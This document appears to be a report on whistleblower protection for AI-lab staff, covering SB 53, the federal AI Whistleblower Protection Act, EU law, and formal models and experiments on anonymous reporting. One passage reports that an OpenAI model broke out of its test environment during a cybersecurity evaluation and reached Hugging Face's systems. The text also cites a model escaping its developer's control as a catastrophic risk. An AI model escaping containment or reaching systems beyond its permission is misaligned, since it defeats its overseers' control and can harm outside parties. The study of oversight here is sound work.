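Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of these kinds:

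- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A danger to 40 people does not qualify, and a danger to hundreds may not either if the harm would occur across many separate incidents.

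In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) ask in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* whether an employee who foresaw the breakout could safely have warned the government, and find the answer unclear. SB 53 would probably have covered this kind of danger. But the employee would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is hard to show before a breakout happens.

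### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a stricter standard for protection against retaliation than for using the anonymous channel. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, which requires only that she be sincere. To bring a retaliation claim, she must have had "reasonable cause to believe" it, which also requires grounds that a reasonable person would accept. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel exactly as the law intends and still have no claim under this provision if her employer identified and punished her.

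This gap is more likely to affect people whose concerns are contested. The engineer can have reasonable cause even if she is wrong, and a dispute among experts should not by itself defeat her claim. But her employer could find several respected colleagues to testify that the test had run long enough, whereas the purchasing clerk would have the supplier's ownership records as evidence.

OpenAI's own promise is broader. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. However, AIWI notes that nothing in the policy establishes that staff could enforce this promise in court where no statute backs it. The law may not cover the engineer, so she may have no protection that she can enforce.

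When an employee does have a claim under SB 53, the remedies are reasonably strong. She can sue her employer for damages and ask for a court order against it, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. The state's fine for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation.

SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a developer from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to do so, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, which leaves fewer people who could have written the report. A developer that wants to protect its safety staff should therefore let everyone else use the channel too.

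### When breaking a framework breaks the law

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks that they publish. Skipping a test promised in a framework was generally legal before, but it now violates California law. The state's general whistleblower statute therefore protects any employee who has reasonable cause to report the violation to the authorities or to a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee does not have to be a "covered employee" under SB 53 or expect the violation to cause deaths.

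The same protection applies if she reports that the developer made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

This narrows the most fundamental supposed difference between AI developers and other companies, which is that concerns at AI developers often involve no broken rule. How much it narrows depends on the engineer's exact complaint. The table assumes that the test concerned a catastrophic risk.

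| What the engineer believes | Breach of SB 53? | Likely handling at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The framework required a full test, and her manager knowingly cut it short | Yes | Investigation |
| The framework required a full test, and her manager misread it | Yes | Unclear, since the report fits both categories |
| The framework left the length to the team, and the team judged badly | Probably not | Review |
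| The team judged badly, and the company publicly called the test complete | Yes, if the statement was materially misleading | Investigation, if Compliance treats it as a breach of law |

In the first two cases, the engineer's complaint resembles the clerk's, because an investigator can compare what happened with a written requirement. The third case is typical of contested concerns, and SB 53 offers much less protection for it. The engineer would have to be a covered employee and show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

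The wording of the frameworks determines how many concerns fall into each group. Stelling and colleagues found them full of phrases such as "as appropriate", and a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 may encourage such phrases, because a precise commitment now creates a legal liability, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove it.

Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish a justification for any material change. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An employee who suspects a breach has to check which version applied when it happened. If the company has since dropped the requirement, she may still have a valid complaint, but it will probably seem less urgent to the person who receives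 it.

Congress might override SB 53 altogether. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that month that would do so. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would revise that part. If Congress passed such a bill without replacing California's duties, a developer that broke its framework could again be breaking only a promise.

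### Federal bills and securities law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the country who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold of 50 casualties, so it would suit the engineer better.

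Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps, including that it covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and they warn that an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. This could be a serious obstacle when the concern is contested. If OpenAI's Compliance team had reviewed the engineer's report and concluded that the right people made the decision, the company could argue that it had responded appropriately.

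The bill also protects reports of illegal conduct only when the conduct breaks federal law. An employee who reported that her company had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, would have to rely on California's protections unless she could also show a substantial danger. The bill does not clearly cover people who work for outside evaluators, which matters more now that OpenAI has invited assessors from four other organisations to work inside the company.

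Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It is with the Senate's health and labor committee, and 22 organisations have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of reaching a vote. The defence bill's contents were evidently not settled by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add stricter chip export controls to it. If the whistleblower amendment is dropped, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January and have to be reintroduced.

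Staff at listed developers, which have included Anthropic since November, already have some federal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include misleading investors about safety. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's separate protections cover only people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so someone who used only the company's hotline would not qualify.

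Partly for this reason, AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who first reported inside their company. This figure doesn't measure the chance of suffering retaliation, and AIWI also reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had started internally. If both figures described the same group, people who started internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. The groups differ, so the true ratio could be far from six. Some gap is inevitable because an employer can hardly punish a report it does not know about.

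### Europe and the White House accord

European law is broader than Californian law in most respects. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that cut a safety test far short might therefore breach European law even if its own framework allowed it.

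An appendix to OpenAI's policy explains what the directive means for its staff. The protection also covers former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone report. It applies even when the law's interpretation or the company's compliance is uncertain. In limited circumstances it covers going to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure. The appendix applies only in EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, so it would do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

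The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could include a staff hotline among its internal controls, and an auditor could ask to see the hotline's records, but neither would give employees a right to report.

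Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as telling the companies to police themselves. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal, so an employee who reported it would need some other ground for protection, such as a misleading public statement by the company about how it manages catastrophic risks.

### Trade secrets and missing figures

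Developers can object that openness about their reporting systems would expose trade secrets. AIWI replies that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees rather than algorithms or business strategies. OpenAI's 13-page policy supports this reply, since it contains nothing about how to train a model.

The objection is stronger for individual cases. A public summary of the engineer's report could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and could identify her. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish. But yearly totals for each type of report would not reveal how a model works. If there were only one or two technical reports a year, a total might still help a manager guess who had reported, so a developer could combine several years. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies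 in which 54% released statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how the written rules work in practice. They do not know how many of OpenAI's staff have heard of the Integrity Line, how many safety concerns Compliance has sent to the board's committee, or how often Compliance has gone no further after deciding that the right people were involved. One developer might receive ten technical reports a year while another with an identical policy receives none. AIWI lists common reasons good policies fail, including informal retaliation, underfunded investigations and managers who ignore the procedure.

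Some of this information should already exist inside the companies, because SB 53 requires the quarterly reports to directors. Anthropic has gone a little further by committing to internal and external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy. It also once shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AIWI describes that disclosure as informal and wants Anthropic to make it regular. Congress could also demand the figures. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues report that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers.

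## Formal models of anonymity and disputed evidence in small groups

Researchers can use formal models to work out when a hotline should protect its users and how much weight a disputed warning deserves, even without figures from developers' hotlines. These models mostly use invented numbers, so they show the direction and rough size of an effect but not how often it occurs.

### Why hiding a name may not hide a person

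Suppose someone reports anonymously that a test for dangerous capabilities stopped after 40 prompts. Apart from the manager who stopped it, only six people knew that number. If the manager has no other clues, he gives each of them a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, of being the reporter.

But two of the six objected openly at the time, and he thinks each of them is five times as likely to report as any of the other four. Weighting the two at 5 each and the four at 1 each gives a total of 14, so he suspects each of the two with probability 5/14, or 36%, and each of the others with probability 1/14, or 7%. If one of the two convinces him that she did not write the report, his suspicion of the other rises to 5/9, or 56%.

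These probabilities come from the manager's beliefs about his staff, so they would be the same no matter who wrote the report. A quiet colleague could use the hotline fairly safely, but an engineer who had argued in the meeting would attract suspicion even if she had reported nothing. Anonymity therefore gives the least protection to people who first raise a concern through ordinary channels, as OpenAI's policy encourages them to do.

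Small anonymity sets are common outside AI too. For *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) read the case studies of Public Concern At Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them, only a few people knew the information, and sometimes only one did, so anonymity software would have helped little. Using such software can even narrow the set. *Snitches Get Stitches* warns that if six people have access to a document and only one of them uses the messaging app Signal, that person should hesitate to leak it through Signal. A channel open only to SB 53's covered employees would also narrow the set.

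An employer may not need to identify a whistleblower in order to retaliate. *Riposte* (2015), which describes an anonymous messaging system, points out that an employer can retaliate against everyone in a group of ten. An AI developer would lose a lot by dismissing six expert researchers, but much less by leaving all six out of the next project.

### Threats and random reviews

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models what happens when a manager can threaten a potential whistleblower in advance. The model has three players: a principal who wants to stop misconduct but cannot see it, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. At an AI developer, these could be a compliance officer, a manager and an engineer. The officer decides how to respond to reports, and the manager can threaten to punish the engineer if the officer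 intervenes.

If the officer intervenes after every report and never otherwise, the manager can tell from an intervention that the engineer reported him. He can threaten to punish the engineer if the officer intervenes, and only then. If the threat keeps her from reporting, he never has to carry it out. The officer then receives no reports and does nothing, even though she would have responded to every one.

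Suppose instead that she intervenes after 80% of reports, and also in 20% of cases when nobody has reported. Reporting now raises the engineer's risk of punishment by 60 percentage points rather than 100. The threat can also now hurt the manager, because he must sometimes punish an engineer who kept quiet, and may lose a good researcher or face a lawsuit as a result. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a successful policy must blur the link between reports and interventions.

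The model also shows why few reports need not mean few problems. The officer may hear nothing either because the manager behaves well or because he behaves badly and his threats work. If reports increase after a new policy, the reason may be that staff are less frightened.

Evidence from Brazil, where the government chose municipalities for corruption audits by lottery, fits this prediction. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, found that once the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. The rise was more than twice as large in the most corrupt third of municipalities as in the least corrupt third. An audit that was coming anyway may have given people cover, but it may also have convinced them that somebody would listen. Muço also considers that companies may have reported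 their own corruption hoping for a lighter punishment, and that some people may have complained maliciously to get rid of the incumbent.

The model depends on the manager's threat being believable. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowers with well-documented cases have probably suffered more than typical hotline users, so these figures show that such threats can be real, but not how often managers carry them out.

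The model also requires the officer to stick to her policy. That would be hard to justify if someone reported that an AI model could help build a weapon, because she would have to ignore one such report in five. She could instead respond to every report and add random reviews. Suppose 10 tests in every 100 prompt a report, and she reviews all of those and a random 20% of the rest. She then reviews 28 tests, and a manager who sees a review can infer only a 36% chance that someone reported that test. If he would put the chance that each of the two open objectors made the report at 36% when he knew there was one, he would put it at 13% when he sees only a review.

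This requires nearly three times as many reviews. The reviewers must also ask the same questions every time, because a pointed question about the 40 prompts would reveal that someone had made a report.

In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) study a similar problem, partly with AI developers in mind. An outside auditor receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses which organisation, or which team within one, to audit next. The target knows the auditor's method and sees every choice. Their measure of privacy, δ, limits how much the target can learn about any one report. If δ is 0.1, seeing the audits adds at most 5 percentage points to the target's chance of guessing correctly whether somebody filed the report.

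Richter and Kusner prove that an auditor cannot do well by sometimes ignoring the reports and choosing a team at random. With ten teams and δ at 0.1, the auditor would pick the team with the most reports at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it always chose at random. They propose instead adding random noise to each team's count of reports and auditing the team with the highest result, so that a large lead outweighs the noise.

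For a single choice between two teams at the same δ, the formula gives a 96% chance of picking the right team if that team leads by ten reports, but only 57% if it leads by one. The method therefore suits a regulator with many reports better than a developer that expects one or two technical reports a year. It also assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and it cannot stop a manager from acting on other clues, such as who objected in a meeting.

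### Adding noise to answers

A developer could ask everyone whether they have an unresolved safety concern, instead of waiting for reports. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a way to protect people who answer "yes" and tests it on garment workers in Bangladesh. In this method, called hard garbling, the survey system records every "yes" correctly but changes a random 20% of "no" answers to "yes".

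If 10% of staff have a concern and say so, the system records "yes" for them and for another 18% of staff who said "no". Of every 28 recorded "yes" answers, 10 are true, or 36%. A manager who obtained the list could not be sure that any particular person on it had complained.

In a simplified form of their model, an employee with a concern answers "yes" if

*b* + (1 − *π*)(*s* − *pK*) ≥ 0.

Here *b* is the employee's satisfaction from speaking up, *s* is the value to her of the company learning about the problem, *p* is the chance that her answer leaks, and *K* is the harm to her if it does. *K* depends on how sure the manager is that she really said "yes". *π* is the share of "no" answers that the system changes to "yes".

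Suppose *b* is 1, *s* is 2, *p* is 0.5, and *K* is 10 times the manager's certainty. Without noise he is certain, so *K* is 10, the total is 1 + (2 − 5) = −2, and she says "no". With 20% noise he is only 36% certain, so *K* falls to about 3.6, the total rises to about 1.2, and she says "yes". A "leak" here includes any visible action the company takes because of her answer, so even a company that keeps perfect records cannot reduce *p* to zero.

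The company can still estimate how many people have concerns, because it knows how much noise it added. It subtracts 0.20 from the recorded share of "yes" answers and divides the result by 0.80. A recorded share of 28% gives (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%. The estimate is much less reliable for a small team.

| | Team of 8 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error if everyone answers honestly without noise | 0.11 | 0.02 |
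| Standard error with 20% noise | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The calculation treats each group as a random sample from a larger workforce. The noise nearly doubles the standard error in both cases, but an estimate of 10% is still usable with an error of 0.04 and not with an error of 0.20. If nobody in the team of eight had a concern, there would still be an 83% chance of at least one recorded "yes". The protection therefore removes the most information in small teams, where people most need it.

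Boudreau and colleagues show how to recover some of this precision by fixing the number of changed answers in each team. In a team of ten where one person has a concern, changing each "no" independently gives a standard error of 0.15. Choosing exactly two of the ten in advance and recording "yes" for both, whatever they answer, cuts it to 0.05. But a manager who knew the method and saw three "yes" answers would know that at least one was real, and could then punish the whole team. Boudreau and colleagues therefore suggest changing answers independently where leaks and retaliation are a serious worry.

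Who creates the noise also matters. In older surveys, respondents roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth. Frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough do, a "yes" again looks genuine. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predicted that such surveys would work no better than direct questions. In their laboratory experiments, the surveys worked much better than predicted, but behavior moved towards the prediction when people could learn from data on how others had played. Hard garbling did better than direct questions.

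Noise can also worry people who have nothing to report. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found that the noise made some respondents fear that others would read their innocent answers as admissions. In several of their experiments, randomized response produced lower estimates than direct questions. Staff at an AI developer might similarly object to a system that records safety concerns they don't have, especially if they distrust whoever runs it.

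Even staff who trust the system can use it only to give simple answers. A computer can record a false "yes", but mixing invented accounts of stopped tests with real ones would be foolish, so the engineer still needs another way to explain what went wrong.

### How much a disputed objection is worth

Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody reports harassment that did not happen. The equivalent assumption would be wrong for disputed technical concerns, because an honest expert can object to a safe launch.

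Suppose that 5% of launches have a serious flaw, and that an expert objects to 70% of flawed launches and 20% of sound ones. Out of 200 launches, 10 are flawed and she objects to 7 of them. She also objects to 38 of the 190 sound ones. So 7 of her 45 objections are right, and one objection raises the probability of a serious flaw from 5% to 16%. If a second expert with the same record objects independently, the probability rises to 39%.

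An investigator who acted only if a flaw was more likely than not would close the report in both cases. But suppose that rerunning the tests costs $2 million and always reveals a flaw, and that launching a flawed model does $20 million of damage. A rerun is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds 10%. The company should therefore rerun the tests after a single objection, but not for every launch. Over 200 launches, it would spend $90 million on 45 reruns and avoid $140 million of damage.

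The answer depends on these costs and on how well the rerun works. If the rerun found only half of all flaws, the threshold would double to 20%, and one objection would no longer be enough. If the damage were $2 billion, as it could be with a dangerous model, even a 1% chance would justify the rerun. A test of substantiation measures only whether the reporter was right, so it leaves out these factors.

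Closing a report as unsubstantiated also hides how carefully anyone investigated it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this problem in Britain's health service, where an "unsubstantiated" result can follow either a real investigation or none. The paper proposes publishing each outcome and what later happened, so that readers can see which dismissed concerns were genuine. An AI developer could do the same internally by reviewing closed reports a year after launch.

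The rise to 39% requires the two experts to judge independently. Colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal papers may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the second expert sometimes relies entirely on the first one's assumption, and then always agrees with her.

| How the second expert judges | Probability of a serious flaw after both object |
|---|---|
| Always independently | 39% |
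| Relies on the first expert's assumption half the time | 21% |
| Always relies on it | 16% |

Shared assumptions weaken approval as evidence in the same way. If one expert objects and five others approve of the launch, the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.1% when the five judged independently, but only to 6.5% when they are all repeating a single judgment. A compliance officer who hears that everyone else on the engineer's team was satisfied should therefore ask how many of them checked the test themselves.

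Silence is weaker evidence than approval, because people may keep their doubts to themselves. After one objection, a second expert's silence lowers the probability from 16% to 6.5% if she always voices her objections, but only to 12% if she voices half of them.

Requiring a second objection before acting would miss many flawed launches for the same reason. Two independent experts would both object to 49% of these launches, and at least one would object to 91%. If each expert voiced only half of her objections, both would speak up about only 12%. Boudreau and colleagues warn against a similar rule for harassment complaints, because a victim is often the only person on the team who has been harassed.

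Harsh punishments can also make accusations less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model an offender who can harm several people. If conviction brings a severe punishment, an offender who has harmed one person has a reason to leave the others alone. The victim then expects nobody to back her up and may stay quiet, so the reports that are made can be very weak evidence of guilt. They propose milder punishment as one remedy.

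This result only partly applies to the engineer's test, because several colleagues saw the same decision and could support one another. The engineer may still wait for someone else to speak first, but she may wait less if the report would lead to a rerun rather than to her manager being fired.

The weight of an objection also depends on who makes it. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of being flawed. If an expert known to worry objects to 90% of flawed launches and 60% of sound ones, her objection raises the probability of a flaw only to 7%. If an enthusiast objects to 40% of flawed launches and 4% of sound ones, his objection raises it to 34%. When a report is fully anonymous, the recipient cannot tell which of them objected, and may need to know this to judge how seriously to take the objection.

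*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) proposes a compromise for panels of experts. The experts submit sealed reports under their own names, and an auditor publishes how many lean each way, but not which ones. The paper proves that outsiders can learn as much about the truth from these totals as from knowing every expert's leaning.

The totals also give experts a stronger reason to report evidence that goes against their leaning. If everyone knows an expert's bias, they partly excuse her for following it. In a large panel whose members nearly always follow their leanings, the reputational reward for resisting is five times as strong if the auditor publishes only totals, and four times as strong if he publishes nothing about leanings, as it is if he publishes each person's leaning.

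The reward depends on people eventually learning who was right and not already knowing the experts' leanings. A developer might meet the second condition with a panel of outside reviewers whose ties only the auditor knew. The six people who knew about the 40 prompts would not meet it, because two had already objected in front of their colleagues.

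## Experiments on who reports and what channels change

Stubben and Welch could not rule out that good management explained their results. Experiments largely avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign participants to different channels or instructions. But experiments are somewhat less realistic, since most participants are students or online workers who play for small sums, and nearly all of them respond to conduct that is plainly wrong.

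### Deniability in a garment factory

The most realistic experiment on reporting took place at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Boudreau and colleagues surveyed 2,245 of its workers by phone about harassment, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. They asked some workers directly and for others used hard garbling, which adds false "yes" answers at random.

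| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% | 4.4 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% | 4.9 |
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% | 4.5 |

These rates exclude the false answers. Garbling raised reporting by between four and five percentage points for all three types of harassment. The percentage increases are much larger for physical and sexual harassment mainly because so few workers reported either when asked directly.

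Boudreau and colleagues also tried two gentler changes: having interviewers build rapport with the workers, and leaving each worker's team out of the survey. Neither significantly increased reporting, although rapport may have affected men and women differently. A developer that wants to reassure its staff might consider both measures before adding noise. Leaving out the team also prevents the company from seeing which teams have a problem.

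The experiment tests only the reporting step. A worker knows whether her supervisor hit her, and anyone can understand her answer without training. The result should therefore apply to an engineer who is sure something is wrong but afraid to say so, and much less to one who keeps quiet because she cannot decide whether 40 prompts were enough.

Developers are now large enough to repeat the experiment on their own staff. Suppose a developer asks 2,500 employees directly whether they have an unresolved safety concern, and asks another 2,500 with 20% noise. If 3% say "yes" when asked directly and noise adds 4.5 percentage points, roughly as it did in the factory, the standard error of the difference is a little over one point, so the effect would be easy to detect. With only 100 safety staff in each group, the standard error would be nearly six points, and a difference of the same size could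 easily be due to chance.

### Loyalty to colleagues

People also keep quiet out of loyalty. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies run on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28).

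The researchers then tried to change people's priorities by asking some participants to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, and others to argue the reverse. Among 142 people, willingness to report on a seven-point scale averaged 4.98 for those who argued for justice and 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. In a repeat with 151 people, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

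Another study used a small real decision instead of imagined offences. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw the work of a supposed earlier participant who had plainly ignored the instructions. They said whether he had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block him from future studies. The fairness writers scored 4.36 and the loyalty writers 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen fairness writer would score higher than a randomly chosen loyalty writer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the essays made no difference.

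In the remaining study, 135 people recalled a time when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Those who reported said fairness had driven them more than loyalty (7.98 versus 4.72 on a ten-point scale). Those who did not report said the reverse (4.51 for fairness and 7.55 for loyalty). People may choose the value that justifies what they did, so this evidence is weaker than that from the essays.

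The essay studies are limited too, because no group wrote about a neutral subject. The fairness essays may have encouraged reporting, the loyalty essays may have discouraged it, or both. The effect may fade quickly. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

The reporter's relationship to the offender affected willingness to report more than the essays did. In the study with 142 people, average willingness fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.31 for a close friend and 4.00 for a family member. The essays made almost no difference when the offender was a stranger, but they changed average willingness by 0.69 points for a friend and 0.88 for a relative.

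These results concern the judging and reporting steps. They also suggest another reason to welcome reports from neighbouring teams. The six people who ran the engineer's test may have worked closely together for months, whereas an engineer on another team would be reporting someone she barely knows.

The evidence is less clear on whether loyalty matters more when an offence seems minor, as a contested concern might. The essays changed willingness to report exam cheating by 0.90 points in the first version of the study but only 0.38 in the second.

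### Loyalty to a mission

An employee who believes in her company's safety mission might see reporting as an act of loyalty. Waytz and colleagues suggest that organisations could encourage reporting by presenting it as a "larger loyalty" to society, but their studies did not test this.

Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, come closer. They argue that many whistleblowers are torn between loyalty to a small group and loyalty to a large one. Thinking abstractly should bring the larger group to mind and so make loyal people more willing to report. One of their experiments gave 192 online workers the fairness or loyalty essays and then showed them a worker who had ignored his instructions. The researchers told half of them that he had done the task 24 hours ago and the other half 12 months ago, because people tend to think more abstractly about distant events.

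| Essay | Offence 24 hours ago | Offence 12 months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 4.44 | 5.09 |
| Fairness | 5.41 | 4.76 |

Distance in time made people who had written about loyalty more willing to report and people who had written about fairness less willing. The contrast between the two groups is statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), but the increase among those who wrote about loyalty is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Distance in time can also dull emotions, so abstract thinking may not be the whole explanation. A separate study of 393 people measured their habit of thinking abstractly instead of trying to change it, and found a small effect in the same direction.

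If the result holds, loyal staff at an AI developer would be least willing to report a test that their team had just cut short, even though the company could still delay the launch then.

The last study in *Conflicting Loyalties* asked 355 people how strongly they identified with all humanity and had them judge two whistleblowing cases, one about a researcher who could expose questionable practices in her own laboratory. Van Houwelingen and colleagues report that, among people who valued loyalty highly, abstract thinking was associated with identifying more with larger groups, which was in turn associated with more support for whistleblowing. But across all participants, the correlation between identifying with humanity and approving of whistleblowing was only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Identifying with humanity therefore does not seem to make people favour whistleblowing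 in general.

These experiments set a colleague's interests against those of a wider community. They leave out a complication that arises at AI developers, where an employee who fears that a scandal would help a less careful rival may believe that humanity's interests give reasons both to report and to stay silent.

A new experiment could separate the two kinds of loyalty. Researchers would first measure how committed staff at AI developers are to the mission. They would then show everyone the same safety lapse, randomly varying whether a close colleague was responsible and whether reporting it would let a rival launch first. If mission loyalty works like loyalty to colleagues, the most committed staff should report less in every version. If it works as a larger loyalty, they should report more, except perhaps when the rival would gain.

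Asking staff what would make them report is unlikely to settle the question. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a later survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz of 150 people from many professions. Participants were poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others mattered, and they expected features of the organisation to matter much more than they appeared to. A developer that asked its engineers might therefore hear mostly about procedures, even if friendship kept them quiet.

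### Legal protection and false reports

Protection against dismissal should encourage honest reports but may also encourage dishonest ones. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this with 600 participants in Hamburg, nearly all of them students.

Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who could only lose money. In each round, the employer could break a fictitious law and gain 50 points at the third party's expense. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, and the employer could then dismiss the employee unless the rules prevented it. About half the employees were less productive than their likely replacement, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them even if they had reported nothing.

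The experiment mainly compared three sets of rules: no protection, protection for anyone who filed a report, and protection only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing. Both kinds of protection made employees more willing to report real wrongdoing. But when any report earned protection, less productive employees also filed false reports to keep their jobs. Prosecutors responded to reports less often, and wrongdoing did not fall as the researchers' model had predicted. When protection required confirmation, there were far fewer false reports and less wrongdoing.

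The experiment therefore tests both the reporting step and the willingness of someone in authority to act. The payoffs show how false reports can interfere with action. An investigation cost the prosecutor 20 points if the employer was innocent and 10 if he was guilty. Doing nothing cost the prosecutor nothing if the employer was innocent and 20 points if he was guilty. With *p* as the probability of guilt, an investigation was the cheaper choice when

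10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) < 20*p*,

which means when *p* was above two thirds.

Suppose 40 of every 100 employers break the law and their employees all report it. If the less productive half of the other 60 employees also file reports, the prosecutor receives 70 reports, of which 40 (57%) are true. At that rate, a prosecutor who cared only about points would ignore them all.

Reports at an AI developer can be much less reliable than that and still deserve attention, since the threshold for rerunning a test in the earlier example was only 10%. But false reports could do some harm, because the experts who check reports have limited time.

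The students also knew whether the employer had broken the law, so a false report was a lie, whereas an engineer can honestly report a problem that turns out not to exist. Protection that depended on confirmation gave the best results in the laboratory, but it would often leave such an engineer unprotected. In the earlier calculation, a single expert's objection meant a 16% chance of a serious flaw. She would have no protection in the other 84% of cases, and she could not know beforehand whether hers was one of them.

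SB 53's standard of reasonable cause avoids this problem but may lead to more dishonest reports, probably most often when a company is about to dismiss people. Inventing a technical concern may also be safer for the reporter than inventing a theft, because it is hard to prove that someone wasn't sincerely concerned.

The stakes were tiny compared with losing a career. Participants earned €21 on average, and an employee's wage for a round was worth about €2.70, paid only if the researchers drew that round. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than their size.

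*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes another laboratory experiment, in which reported misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, as the paper says is usual in practice. The engineer may not want anyone punished, so for her the nearest equivalent of weak punishment would be a review that never changes a decision. The experiment is a reason to check that reviews sometimes change decisions, though a company can learn from a report without punishing anyone.

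### Test reports to nearly 250 companies

A willing reporter still needs a working channel. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four invented concerns to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. One fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, and about 10% did not respond promptly.

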